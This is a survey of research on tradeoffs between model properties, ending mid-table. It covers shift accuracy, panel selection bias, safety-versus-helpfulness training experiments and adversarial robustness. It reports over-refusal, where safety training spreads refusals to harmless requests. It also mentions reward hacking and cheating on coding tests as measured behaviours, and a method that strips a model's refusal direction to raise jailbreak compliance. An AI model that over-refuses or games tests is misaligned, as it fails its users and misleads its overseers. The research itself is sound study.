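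To show how earlier studies could have missed the tradeoff, Teney and colleagues plotted only the standard models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, much like one in the 2022 study, because familiar accuracy was almost constant while shifted accuracy varied widely. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the variation that revealed the tradeoff. Combining networks with different overall levels of shifted accuracy also obscured it, as combining model families can.

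They found negative patterns on four of five other datasets without the special training method. The tradeoff was clear for sorting research abstracts by subject and for identifying birds against misleading backgrounds. For detecting toxic comments, it was stronger when they retrained the whole network than when they retrained only the last layer. For classifying yearbook portraits, the correlation was mostly positive, with a small tradeoff among the most accurate models. On the fifth dataset, hospital readmission, the correlation was mostly positive throughout.

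Some reviewers objected that finding a negative correlation was unsurprising, since nobody had claimed that the correlation was always positive. In an appendix to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues reply that earlier papers had still advised developers to prioritize accuracy on familiar data. They claim only that negative correlations occur, and say that it is hard to estimate how often. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 are more accurate than all their models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, so the tradeoff they found is a limit of their own training methods.

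### What later studies found

The sign of the correlation can depend on whether the training labels are correct and on when training stops. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits whose colour was a partly reliable clue to the answer. When some training labels were wrong and the networks learned to reproduce them, accuracy on familiar data was negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted data. The correlation was positive when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks learned the wrong ones.

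Even a large, varied panel of models may not reveal a tradeoff. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, and the overall correlations were still positive. They then searched for groups of test examples on which the correlation was negative. Across 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 on the full shifted test set but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images.

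A search like this could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples using some models and tested the result on others. The strong positive correlation remained in random subsets. The −0.60 comes from images selected to make the correlation as low as possible, so it is not typical of chest X-rays. But it shows that the average over a test set can hide a large group of cases on which the more accurate models do worse. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes the related criticism that many popular test sets leave out the kinds of shift that would do harm.

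Salaudeen and colleagues also suggest adding models until one more changes the correlation by less than 1%. For Camelyon17, this took 610 models. This rule protects against sampling error but not against selection, because adding more models that passed the same filter would only make a biased correlation more stable.

### Range restriction

A correlation weakens when the models in a panel cover only a narrow range of one property, which statisticians call range restriction. Teney and colleagues cite a study that found no correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. Every model in that study had been tuned for accuracy on familiar data, and all the methods scored 98–99% on it, so there was almost no variation to correlate with accuracy on shifted data.

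If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, and selection on X reduces the standard deviation of X to a fraction u of its original value, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

A true correlation of −0.6 shrinks to −0.35 if the panel has half the full spread, and to −0.18 if it has a quarter. Detecting a correlation of −0.6 with 80% power takes about 20 models, while detecting −0.18 takes about 230.

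When a developer releases only models above a minimum safety score, any panel of its released models covers a narrower range of that score. This doesn't create a correlation between the score and another property, but it weakens one that already exists. The slope from regressing the other property on the score is more robust. If the relationship is linear, the selection doesn't change the slope, although the narrower range makes the estimate less precise.

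When the relationship between two properties is curved, the range of models sampled can determine the sign of the correlation as well as its strength. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers on accuracy and on how well they could flag images unlike their training data. The two rose together up to an accuracy of about 76%, the level of a standard baseline network, with a rank correlation of +0.38. Above that level, the ability to flag unfamiliar images declined. Sampling only the stronger models would therefore suggest a tradeoff, even though the two properties rise together among weaker models. The study attributes the decline to training techniques that raise accuracy, so it doesn't show that accuracy itself causes the decline.

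### What a study should disclose about its panel

Readers can judge these problems only if researchers explain how they chose their models. A useful inclusion rule is specific enough for someone else to apply, such as "every chat model with at least seven billion parameters that these six companies released in 2026". Researchers should also say whether they fixed the rule before seeing any scores, and list any models they tested but left out. Reporting how much the models vary on each score would help readers check for range restriction.

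Missing scores can have the same effect as unreleased models. If companies publish a safety result mainly when it is good, a panel built from published results will underrepresent models that did poorly. Researchers can compare the models that have both scores with those that have only one, then recalculate the correlation with very high and very low values in place of the missing scores.

Developers who publish comparisons of their own models should say how many checkpoints (versions saved during or after training) they considered and how they chose among them. Outside researchers usually can't find this out, but they can say that their results apply only to released models.

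### Whether unreleased checkpoints would solve the problem

Adding unreleased checkpoints would weaken the release filter but could easily create a different distortion. A checkpoint from early in training tends to be bad at most things, so including many of them makes good properties appear positively correlated. Suppose the finished models in a panel have a correlation of −0.47. We add an equal number of early checkpoints with the same spread and correlation, but with scores three standard deviations lower on both properties. The correlation across the whole panel becomes +0.55, so adding models that nobody would use has hidden the negative correlation among the finished ones.

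Checkpoints from a single training run are even more closely related than models in a family, so each one adds little information. Teney and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking at each pretrained network separately. Their results are relevant to decisions developers make, because on several datasets the epoch with the best accuracy on familiar data was not the one with the best accuracy on shifted data.

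The most useful additions would be versions that a developer seriously considered releasing, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers could report the correlation with these versions, for readers who want to know what developers could build, and without them, for customers choosing among released models. Researchers who train all the models themselves, as Chang and colleagues did with their 150 small ones, can include every candidate, but they may not be able to afford to train models as large as the commercial ones.

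## Experiments that change one model

A more direct test of a tradeoff is to change one model's training and measure both safety properties again, because even a carefully chosen panel of models compares separate products.

Comparing different models and changing one model can give opposite results on the same test. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) scored 28 models and model versions on how safely and helpfully they act as agents. In the published scores, safety and helpfulness correlate at about +0.49, so the safer models tended to be more helpful. Plaut then trained four of these models to act more safely, and all four became less helpful. Clutch size and survival in birds showed the same kind of reversal.

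### Designing the experiment

The ideal experiment trains two copies of one base model in the same way except for one ingredient. The copy that doesn't get the ingredient gets an equal amount of ordinary data instead, so that the amount of training can't explain a difference between them. Developer, pretraining and release date can't explain a difference either, because the copies share all three, and no company has decided which copy the researcher sees.

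Chance can still produce a difference between two versions of the same model. Published figures for Chang and colleagues' 150 small models imply that jailbreak failure rates varied with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points among copies of the same base model that differed only in their safety-training seed. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard error of 2.1 × √2 = 3.0 points and must exceed about 6 points to be significant. With three runs of each version, a difference of about 3.4 points between the averages is enough.

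One change also gives only one comparison. By repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger versions of the ingredient, a researcher can trace a curve. Here are invented results for an old method at three strengths and a new method at one:

| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old, weak | 80 | 90 |
| Old, medium | 90 | 80 |
| Old, strong | 95 | 65 |
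| New | 92 | 78 |

At equal safety, the new method is about four points more helpful than the old one. A straight line between the medium and strong runs gives an estimated helpfulness score of 74% for the old method when the model refuses 92% of harmful requests. Comparing the new method with the medium run alone would miss this improvement, because the new method gains two points on one score and loses two on the other.

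The slope of the old curve is the amount of helpfulness the model loses for each point of safety it gains under that method. The loss is one point at the weak end and three at the strong end. The Pareto frontier is made up of the best results from all methods, so one method's curve gives only a lower bound on it.

### Agents that became safer and less helpful

Plaut's experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with tools simulated by a language model. Another language model scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. An agent that guessed the dose scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Refusing a task outright typically scores 0 for helpfulness and 3 for safety.

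An agent can get full marks on both scores by finding out what it needs to know before acting, so the scoring doesn't force a tradeoff. The two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01) among the recorded attempts that Plaut used as training data.

Plaut trained four open-weight models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two responses to the same task more probable relative to the worse one. Plaut trained each model in five ways: on safety, on helpfulness, on safety then helpfulness, on helpfulness then safety, and on the average of the two scores. Using two training strengths for each gave ten trained versions of each model. Plaut repeated everything with three random splits of the tasks, and used two judges so that the judge whose scores guided the training never graded the result.

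These are the average changes at the gentler strength, calculated from the published scores for all four models and both judges:

| Training | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| Safety only | +0.83 | −0.53 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | +0.70 | −0.38 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | +0.77 | −0.51 |
| Both at once | +0.62 | −0.51 |

Across all 40 trained versions, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.88, R² = 0.77). Plaut found no clear Pareto improvement, even though the training data included attempts by models such as GPT-5.1 that scored well on both.

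This is good evidence of a tradeoff under this method, but weak evidence that the tradeoff is unavoidable. Training on both scores at once did worse on both than training on safety and then on helpfulness, so it didn't reach the best combinations in this experiment. It also used far less data, because Plaut kept only pairs with a large gap in the average of the two scores. That left about 2,100 pairs from one judge and 3,600 from the other, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for each single goal. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, the shortage of data or a real conflict between the two goals.

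The R² of 0.77 also overstates how regular the tradeoff was. It is high partly because the helpfulness-only runs changed little compared with the others, and partly because Llama 3.1 8B changed more than the other three models. If we leave out the helpfulness-only runs and compare each model's versions only with one another, the correlation weakens from −0.88 to about −0.54.

The loss of helpfulness also depended on the judges. Models trained on GPT-5 mini's scores and graded by Qwen 3 32B lost 0.95 points of helpfulness for each point of safety they gained. With Qwen 3 32B scoring the training data and GPT-5 mini grading, the loss was 0.40 points. In that second group, training Qwen 2.5 7B on both goals at the stronger setting raised its safety from 1.06 to 1.46 and its helpfulness from 1.84 to 1.92. The small rise in helpfulness may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss.

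Plaut's main finding was that 84% of the safety gain survived later training on helpfulness. This may be because the helpfulness training had very little effect, as the first row of the table suggests. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out.

### Adding safety data to a base model

Plaut's four models had already had safety training from their developers. In one experiment in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) came closer to the ideal design by starting from a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained two copies on the same 60,000 examples in several languages. One copy also got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got 20,000 ordinary examples in several languages.

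GPT-5 mini then compared the copies' answers to harmless requests that sound risky. Yoon and colleagues measure the downside of safety training as the share of comparisons won by the copy trained without safety data, so 50% means no difference. That copy won 57.9% of comparisons in English but only 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, where the copy trained with safety data more often gave the more useful answer.

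With 300 comparisons per language, the 95% interval for English is about 52% to 64%, so the decline in English is probably not due to the choice of prompts. It could still come from chance variation in training, because each copy had only one training run.

Yoon and colleagues think the loss was smaller outside English because safety behaviour learned from English data was only weakly active in other languages. That could explain a figure near 50%, but not why the copy with safety data did better. The two sets of 20,000 examples also differ in language, source and style, and the safety examples may contain better-written answers. The experiment therefore measures the effect of swapping one dataset for another, and safety is only part of the difference. They also don't report how much safer the copy with safety data became, so we can't compare the loss in English with any gain in safety.

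Most of the study doesn't retrain models, but takes finished ones and removes from their weights the direction that drives refusals. In Gemma-3-27B, this raised the share of unsafe answers to English jailbreak prompts from 5% to 84%. The altered model was also judged less useful on harmless requests, winning only 8% to 24% of the English comparisons, depending on the benchmark. Its answers were typically about 30% shorter, which may have counted against them, but it also did slightly worse on ordinary tests. Removing a behaviour from a finished model can damage its other abilities, so this method doesn't show what the model would have been like without safety training.

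### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer a gradient-based explanation of why safety training can cause over-refusal even when every training example is correct. The gradient for a training example is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would increase the error on that example fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way.

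The gradients measured in Llama-2-7B-Chat were similar across examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so those examples' effects added up. The gradients varied more across examples that teach it to answer harmless requests, so they partly cancelled out.

Chen and colleagues then took harmless requests that sound risky and calculated two gradients for each, one for the correct answer and one for a refusal. The gradients from harmful requests were more similar to the refusal gradient. Let m be the log probability of refusing such a request minus the log probability of answering it. If ḡ is the average gradient from harmful requests, a training step of size η moves the parameters by −ηḡ. To a first approximation, this changes m by

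η × (g_refuse · ḡ − g_answer · ḡ),

where each dot product measures how far two gradients point the same way. If the two products were 0.5 and 0.2, each step would raise m by 0.3η. The model would become more likely to refuse the harmless request even though no example had taught it to. Training on the correct answer pushes the other way, but the push from harmful requests is more consistent.

This mechanism would produce a tradeoff under ordinary training. Chen and colleagues propose a remedy based on it, called GOAL. When the model learns from a harmless request that sounds risky, GOAL removes the part of the gradient that lies along the main directions of the harmful requests' gradients. GOAL also trains the model to represent the two kinds of request differently.

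Chen and colleagues tested GOAL with 500 training examples, of which 200 were harmful, 200 plainly harmless, and 100 harmless but risky-sounding. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered and the second is the percentage score for safety on JailbreakBench:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 62 / 90 | 58 / 96 | 70 / 97 |
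| Llama-2-7B | 26 / 96 | 66 / 96 | 77 / 96 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 / 96 | 59 / 97 | 73 / 97 |

Ordinary fine-tuning used the same over-refusal examples, so comparing the last two columns shows what the method adds. GOAL answered 11 to 14 points more of the harmless prompts than ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss on JailbreakBench. The gradient change alone accounted for 6 to 11 points, which gives the explanation some support. That support is indirect because GOAL changes the gradients from harmless requests and leaves those from harmful requests as they are.

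For both Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on suitable examples. These models date from 2023 and are known for refusing too much, so they started far inside the frontier. Their safety scores were also close to the maximum, which makes small losses hard to see. On a second set of safety tests, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 99.8% to 98.6%.

### From competing data to safe completions

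The idea that helpfulness and harmlessness compete in training is older than these experiments. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic described it in April 2022 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked people to compare pairs of responses. In conversations about ordinary tasks, people chose the more helpful response. When they were trying to provoke the model, they chose the more harmful one, so that the model could learn to avoid such responses.

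Bai, Jones and colleagues used these choices to train preference models, which predict which response people would prefer and supply the reward for reinforcement learning. A preference model trained only on the helpfulness data did worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and vice versa. The two datasets conflicted directly, but a preference model trained on both could do well on both, because it could infer from the conversation which standard applied.

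Some of the tension remained in the finished assistants, which could be too cautious. This was partly because the models learned what to avoid from the harmlessness data but saw few examples there of how to handle a harmful request well. An evasive reply was an easy way to avoid harm.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, December 2022) changed the source of the harmlessness data. A model criticised and rewrote its own responses according to a short list of written principles, and was then trained on the revisions. In the next stage, an AI model replaced people in comparing responses for harmlessness, while people still made the helpfulness comparisons.

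They plotted helpfulness against harmlessness at many points during training, which gave a curve for each method. The new method's models were more harmless at a given level of helpfulness. These curves are much better evidence that the frontier moved than one improved model would be. But they had also told the raters to prefer responses that explained an objection over evasive ones, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in what counted as a good response. The comparison also didn't include a dedicated test of over-refusal.

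In 2025, OpenAI went further in the same direction with safe-completions training, which rewards safe answers for being useful. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with an earlier product and also ran a controlled experiment comparing the new training with the older refusal training. The controlled experiment matters more here because the two products differ in many ways besides their safety training.

The new training improved both safety and helpfulness, so the refusal-trained model was not on the frontier. The largest safety gains were on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, such as biology questions where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one may not. A threshold on perceived harm can't produce that kind of partial answer. The comparison doesn't trace a full curve for either method, so it doesn't show how far refusal training could have gone with better examples near the boundary.

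### Protecting capabilities during safety training

Experiments on one model can also measure the alignment tax directly, as the model's score on capability tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The result depends on the tests and the training method, and it can be negative.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, tried to reduce the tax by changing the direction of each training step. They calculated gradients on a few hundred examples of general tasks, then removed from each safety gradient the part that lay along those gradients. For example, if the safety gradient is (3, 4) and the only general gradient points along (1, 0), the update uses (0, 4). To a first approximation, this step doesn't change performance on the general examples. The approximation becomes less accurate as the parameters move, so they recalculated the general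 gradients every few steps.

These are some of the results for two models after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first three rows are safety tests, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and higher is better throughout:

| Test | Llama before | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, modified training | Qwen before | Qwen, ordinary training | Qwen, modified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
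| WildChat | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Stereotype | 89.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

The result for Qwen2.5-7B looks like an outward move. Ordinary training lowered its IFEval score by 12 points, and the modified training recovered nearly all of that loss with little change in safety, although its MMLU score fell by another 1.5 points.

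Llama3.1-8B is harder to judge because it recovered 14 points on IFEval but lost 14 on WildChat and 5 on StrongReject. This could be a move along the old curve, as in the invented example. Sun and colleagues also tested a simple way to soften safety training by averaging the trained model's weights with the original ones. This gave 83.3 on StrongReject and 62.1 on IFEval. On a straight line between that result and ordinary training, the IFEval score would be about 49 at the modified method's StrongReject score and about 54 at its WildChat score. The modified method scored 57.7 on IFEval, which suggests a modest outward move. The averaging method's real curve may bulge above the straight line, so the advantage could be smaller.

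The paper's summary figure makes the results look better than they are. It averages the percentage changes from the original model's scores on ten tests, and for Llama it rises from 19.7% to 33.0%. Without SimpleQA, a test of difficult factual questions, it would have fallen. The SimpleQA score rose only from 0.28% to 3.28%, but this has a large effect on the average because the original model scored just 1.9%.

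The method protects only the capabilities that the general examples cover, so one that nobody thought to include could still get worse. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO, it scored 1.9% on SimpleQA with only examples of helpful answers and 3.4% after they added examples about truthfulness. They also tested resistance to only one kind of automated jailbreak, and say broader tests are necessary.

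### A panel and an experiment in one study

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) correlated scores on 33 tests of aligned behaviour across 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, and then changed the training of a single model. The tests covered topics such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

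The average rank correlation over the 528 pairs of tests was +0.107. Shuffling the scores among the models gave an average between −0.019 and +0.029 in 95% of cases, so the tests are more closely related than chance would explain. Adjusting for capability reduced the average to +0.063. But shuffling treats the models as unrelated, although they all come from one developer. A general improvement from one release to the next could produce an average this small.

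From the panel alone, we might expect training a model on one kind of good behaviour to do little for the others. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. They trained one copy only on standard data, and for the other they replaced 5% of the data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction.

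The second copy did better on 44 of 53 tests not used in training, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

The new conversations might have helped regardless of what the training rewarded. As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another copy on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This copy did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the copy rewarded for the 15 traits improved on seven. The reward therefore seems to matter more than the conversation topics.

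Another training run used only conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Petrova and Burden suspected this kind of transfer between behaviours but couldn't test for it with finished models. It was barely visible in the panel, where a correlation of 0.1 means that a model one standard deviation better on one test is expected to be only a tenth of a standard deviation better on another. The 13 models differ in size, purpose and much else, which can hide a shared response to one kind of training.

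They also looked for costs:

| Measure | Standard training (%) | With trait data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on alignment tests | 13.2 | 23.9 |
| Refusals in everyday conversations | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| Following instructions | 16.4 | 17.6 |

The model refused 12 more of every thousand everyday conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how many of these refusals were mistaken, so this could be a small tradeoff with helpfulness. The extra refusals don't account for most of the gains, because scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests in a comparison limited to prompts that neither model refused. That comparison has a selection effect, since it leaves out prompts that the new training caused the model to refuse, but the gains are consistent across tests.

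On these tests, the intervention improved both alignment and capability over the baseline. It is less clear how much of the improvement would replicate, because the error bars reflect the choice of test prompts, not variation between training runs. Replacing standard training data with conversations about good behaviour improved software engineering by seven points, a surprising result that ordinary variation between runs might partly explain. The average gain was also smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests drawn from real use, where a model is less likely to suspect it is being tested.

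### Scale, cost and failed searches

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far smaller than those frontier developers work with. Sun and colleagues provide a limited check on the effect of size by repeating their work on three sizes of Qwen2.5. Ordinary DPO on safety data reduced IFEval scores by 29% of their original value at 0.5 billion parameters, 4% at 3 billion and 2% at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning reduced them by 24%, 6% and 11%. Scores fell most in the smallest model under both methods, but supervised fine-tuning reduced them more at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, so we can't tell from these results whether the drop would be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

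The training was also narrower than a frontier developer's. Plaut added a small set of new weights to each model and trained on 72 tasks at a time, and Chen and colleagues used 500 examples. A large developer trains on many goals together and can collect new data wherever a model does badly, which probably makes it easier to improve two properties at once. But frontier developers may already have made the easy improvements, in which case the remaining tradeoffs could be steeper than in these experiments. The study by Jagadeesh and colleagues is the closest to frontier practice. It found improvements, but it tested adding only one ingredient, in one amount.

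A method that improves both properties shows that the earlier model's tradeoff was avoidable, but avoiding it can still take extra time and work. Sun and colleagues' method increased the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, and the trait data took up 5% of a reinforcement learning run, which could have been used for something else. Someone also has to write the examples, build the tests and check for new problems. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose how much of this to do, and a competitor that skips it may release a more capable model sooner.

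We can learn more from a failed search for a better method if the search was thorough. Plaut's result would be stronger evidence of a real limit if the models had also failed after training on plentiful examples of agents that were both safe and helpful. Researchers could check this by training the same four models to imitate GPT-5.1's best attempts directly. If the models still couldn't do well on both scores, they might not be capable enough to carry out the careful strategy at all. Testing larger models from the same families could help show whether that was the reason.

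## A precedent: accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

Since about 2018, researchers have been looking for a way around an apparent tradeoff between accuracy and adversarial robustness in image classifiers, and their results are public. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters an image to fool it. Under the usual rules, the attacker may change every pixel by up to a small amount ε (epsilon). Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under attack.

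### Eighteen classifiers

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 classifiers from seven families of network design, dating from 2012 to 2017. All were designed for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each classifier, they measured how large a change an attacker needed to make it give a particular wrong answer. The more accurate classifiers generally needed smaller changes, and the study summarised the relationship as

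change needed = 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate),

with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Halving the error rate lowers the change needed by 0.029 × 0.69 = 0.02. That is about 60% of the change needed to fool AlexNet, the oldest classifier and the most robust.

Su and colleagues fitted this line only to the six classifiers on the panel's Pareto frontier, which slopes downward by construction. The other 12 include MobileNet-0.50, which was about as accurate as AlexNet (59.1% against 56.9%) but among the easiest to fool. Network design mattered more than size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust and mostly more accurate too, the reverse of the pattern across the frontier.

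The panel also contained no classifier trained to resist attacks, and the attacks used to fit the line succeeded almost every time on all 18, so the study compared classifiers that were all fragile, to different degrees. Even so, *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) cites the result as support for a general law that accuracy and robustness conflict.

### A distribution on which no classifier can do both

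Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had better evidence in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), because they changed how a network was trained. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly finds the most damaging permitted alteration of each training image and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. When they used the full training sets, this lowered accuracy on unaltered images. To explain why, they constructed a data distribution on which the conflict between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable.

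Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is small. Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and it has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

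An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature when the label is +1, which moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the label were −1, and a classifier that averages them is right 0.1% of the time. The attack is too small to change the sign of the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

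No other classifier can do well on both measures. The difficult examples are those in which the reliable feature and the weak features point to different labels. Without an attack, this happens in 5% of examples, and the weak features are right. Under attack, it happens in 95%, and the reliable feature is right. A classifier can't tell from the example alone whether it has been attacked. If it follows the reliable feature in a fifth of these conflicts, it gets a fifth of the 5% wrong without an attack, so its ordinary accuracy is 99%. Under attack, it gets a fifth of the 95% right, so its robust accuracy is 19%. In the other 5% of attacked examples, the features agree on the wrong label. The classifier could get these right only by contradicting features that agree, which would lose far more ordinary accuracy.

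If the reliable feature is right with probability p, a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, each percentage point of ordinary accuracy above 95% lowers this upper limit by 19 percentage points. The limit holds for every training method and any amount of data.

The proof assumes that the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can change each weak feature by at least 2η. If the reliable feature were always right (p = 1), it alone would give perfect scores on both measures. If the attacker could change features by only half of η, averaging the weak features would still give the right answer 93% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore presents the theorem as a claim that such distributions exist, which leaves open whether photographs resemble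 one of them.

### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that they do not. They measured how far each image is from the nearest training image with a different label, taking the largest difference in any pixel as the distance:

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
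|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

If different classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and an attack moves an image by at most ε = 0.031. An attacked picture of a cat is therefore still at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every image of another class, so "cat" remains the nearest class. The toy distribution has no such gap, because its normal distributions overlap and its reliable feature is sometimes wrong.

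This argument shows that a suitable classifier exists if the datasets are representative, but it doesn't show how to find one. The proof defines the classifier using every image that belongs to each class. If we have only a training set, a new picture of a cat may well be closer to a dog in that set than to any of the cats. The condition is also easy to meet. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel, so most collections without near-duplicates would meet it even if someone assigned the labels at random.

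Yang and colleagues also looked at why trained networks fall short. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5% and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 43.5%. But the same network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images. It had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much of its robustness did not carry over to new ones.

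They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to help it generalise. With TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy and robustness, dropout raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and dropout slightly lowered robust accuracy there when used with plain adversarial training. On MNIST, the larger of their two networks was as accurate with TRADES as with ordinary training (99.6% against 99.5%) and much more robust (98.7% against 86.0%). The size of the tradeoff therefore varied a lot between datasets.

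### More data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a shortage of data can produce a tradeoff even when a perfect solution exists. A simplified version of its example has two inputs, and the correct output always equals the first input. The fitting method picks the smallest weights that match its examples. With no relevant examples, it gives both inputs a weight of 0. We then add a correct example in which both inputs and the output are 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 match it, and the smallest are ½ and ½.

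If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variances λ₁ and λ₂, the average squared error changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. Adding the correct example therefore makes predictions worse whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. One more example with a different mix of inputs would set the weights to 1 and 0, so the error comes from having too few examples. Adversarial training also adds correct examples, and it can make predictions worse in a similar way.

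Their remedy was robust self-training. An ordinary network labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second network then gets adversarial training on these as well as the original images. For linear regression without noise, they proved that this method improves robustness without increasing ordinary error. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
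|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The extra images improved both the ordinary accuracy and the robustness of the adversarially trained network. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between networks trained on the same data. In that comparison, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. When the attacker rotated and shifted images instead of changing pixels, training the network to resist the attack didn't lower ordinary accuracy, even without extra data.

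Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but began to reduce it as the number grew. Raghunathan and colleagues instead found that the loss of accuracy shrank as they added labelled images. Both could be right if the loss first grows and then shrinks, as it does in a theoretical model that Raghunathan and colleagues cite.

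### Where the gap stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists 98 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10. It tests them with AutoAttack, which *RobustBench*, the paper introducing the leaderboard, describes as a combination of several attacks. It also accepts stronger attacks from outsiders, one of which cut an entry's robust accuracy from 75.3% to 73.1%. These are averages for three groups of ten:

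| Places on the leaderboard | Robust accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 70.2 | 93.5 |
| 41–50 | 57.4 | 87.7 |
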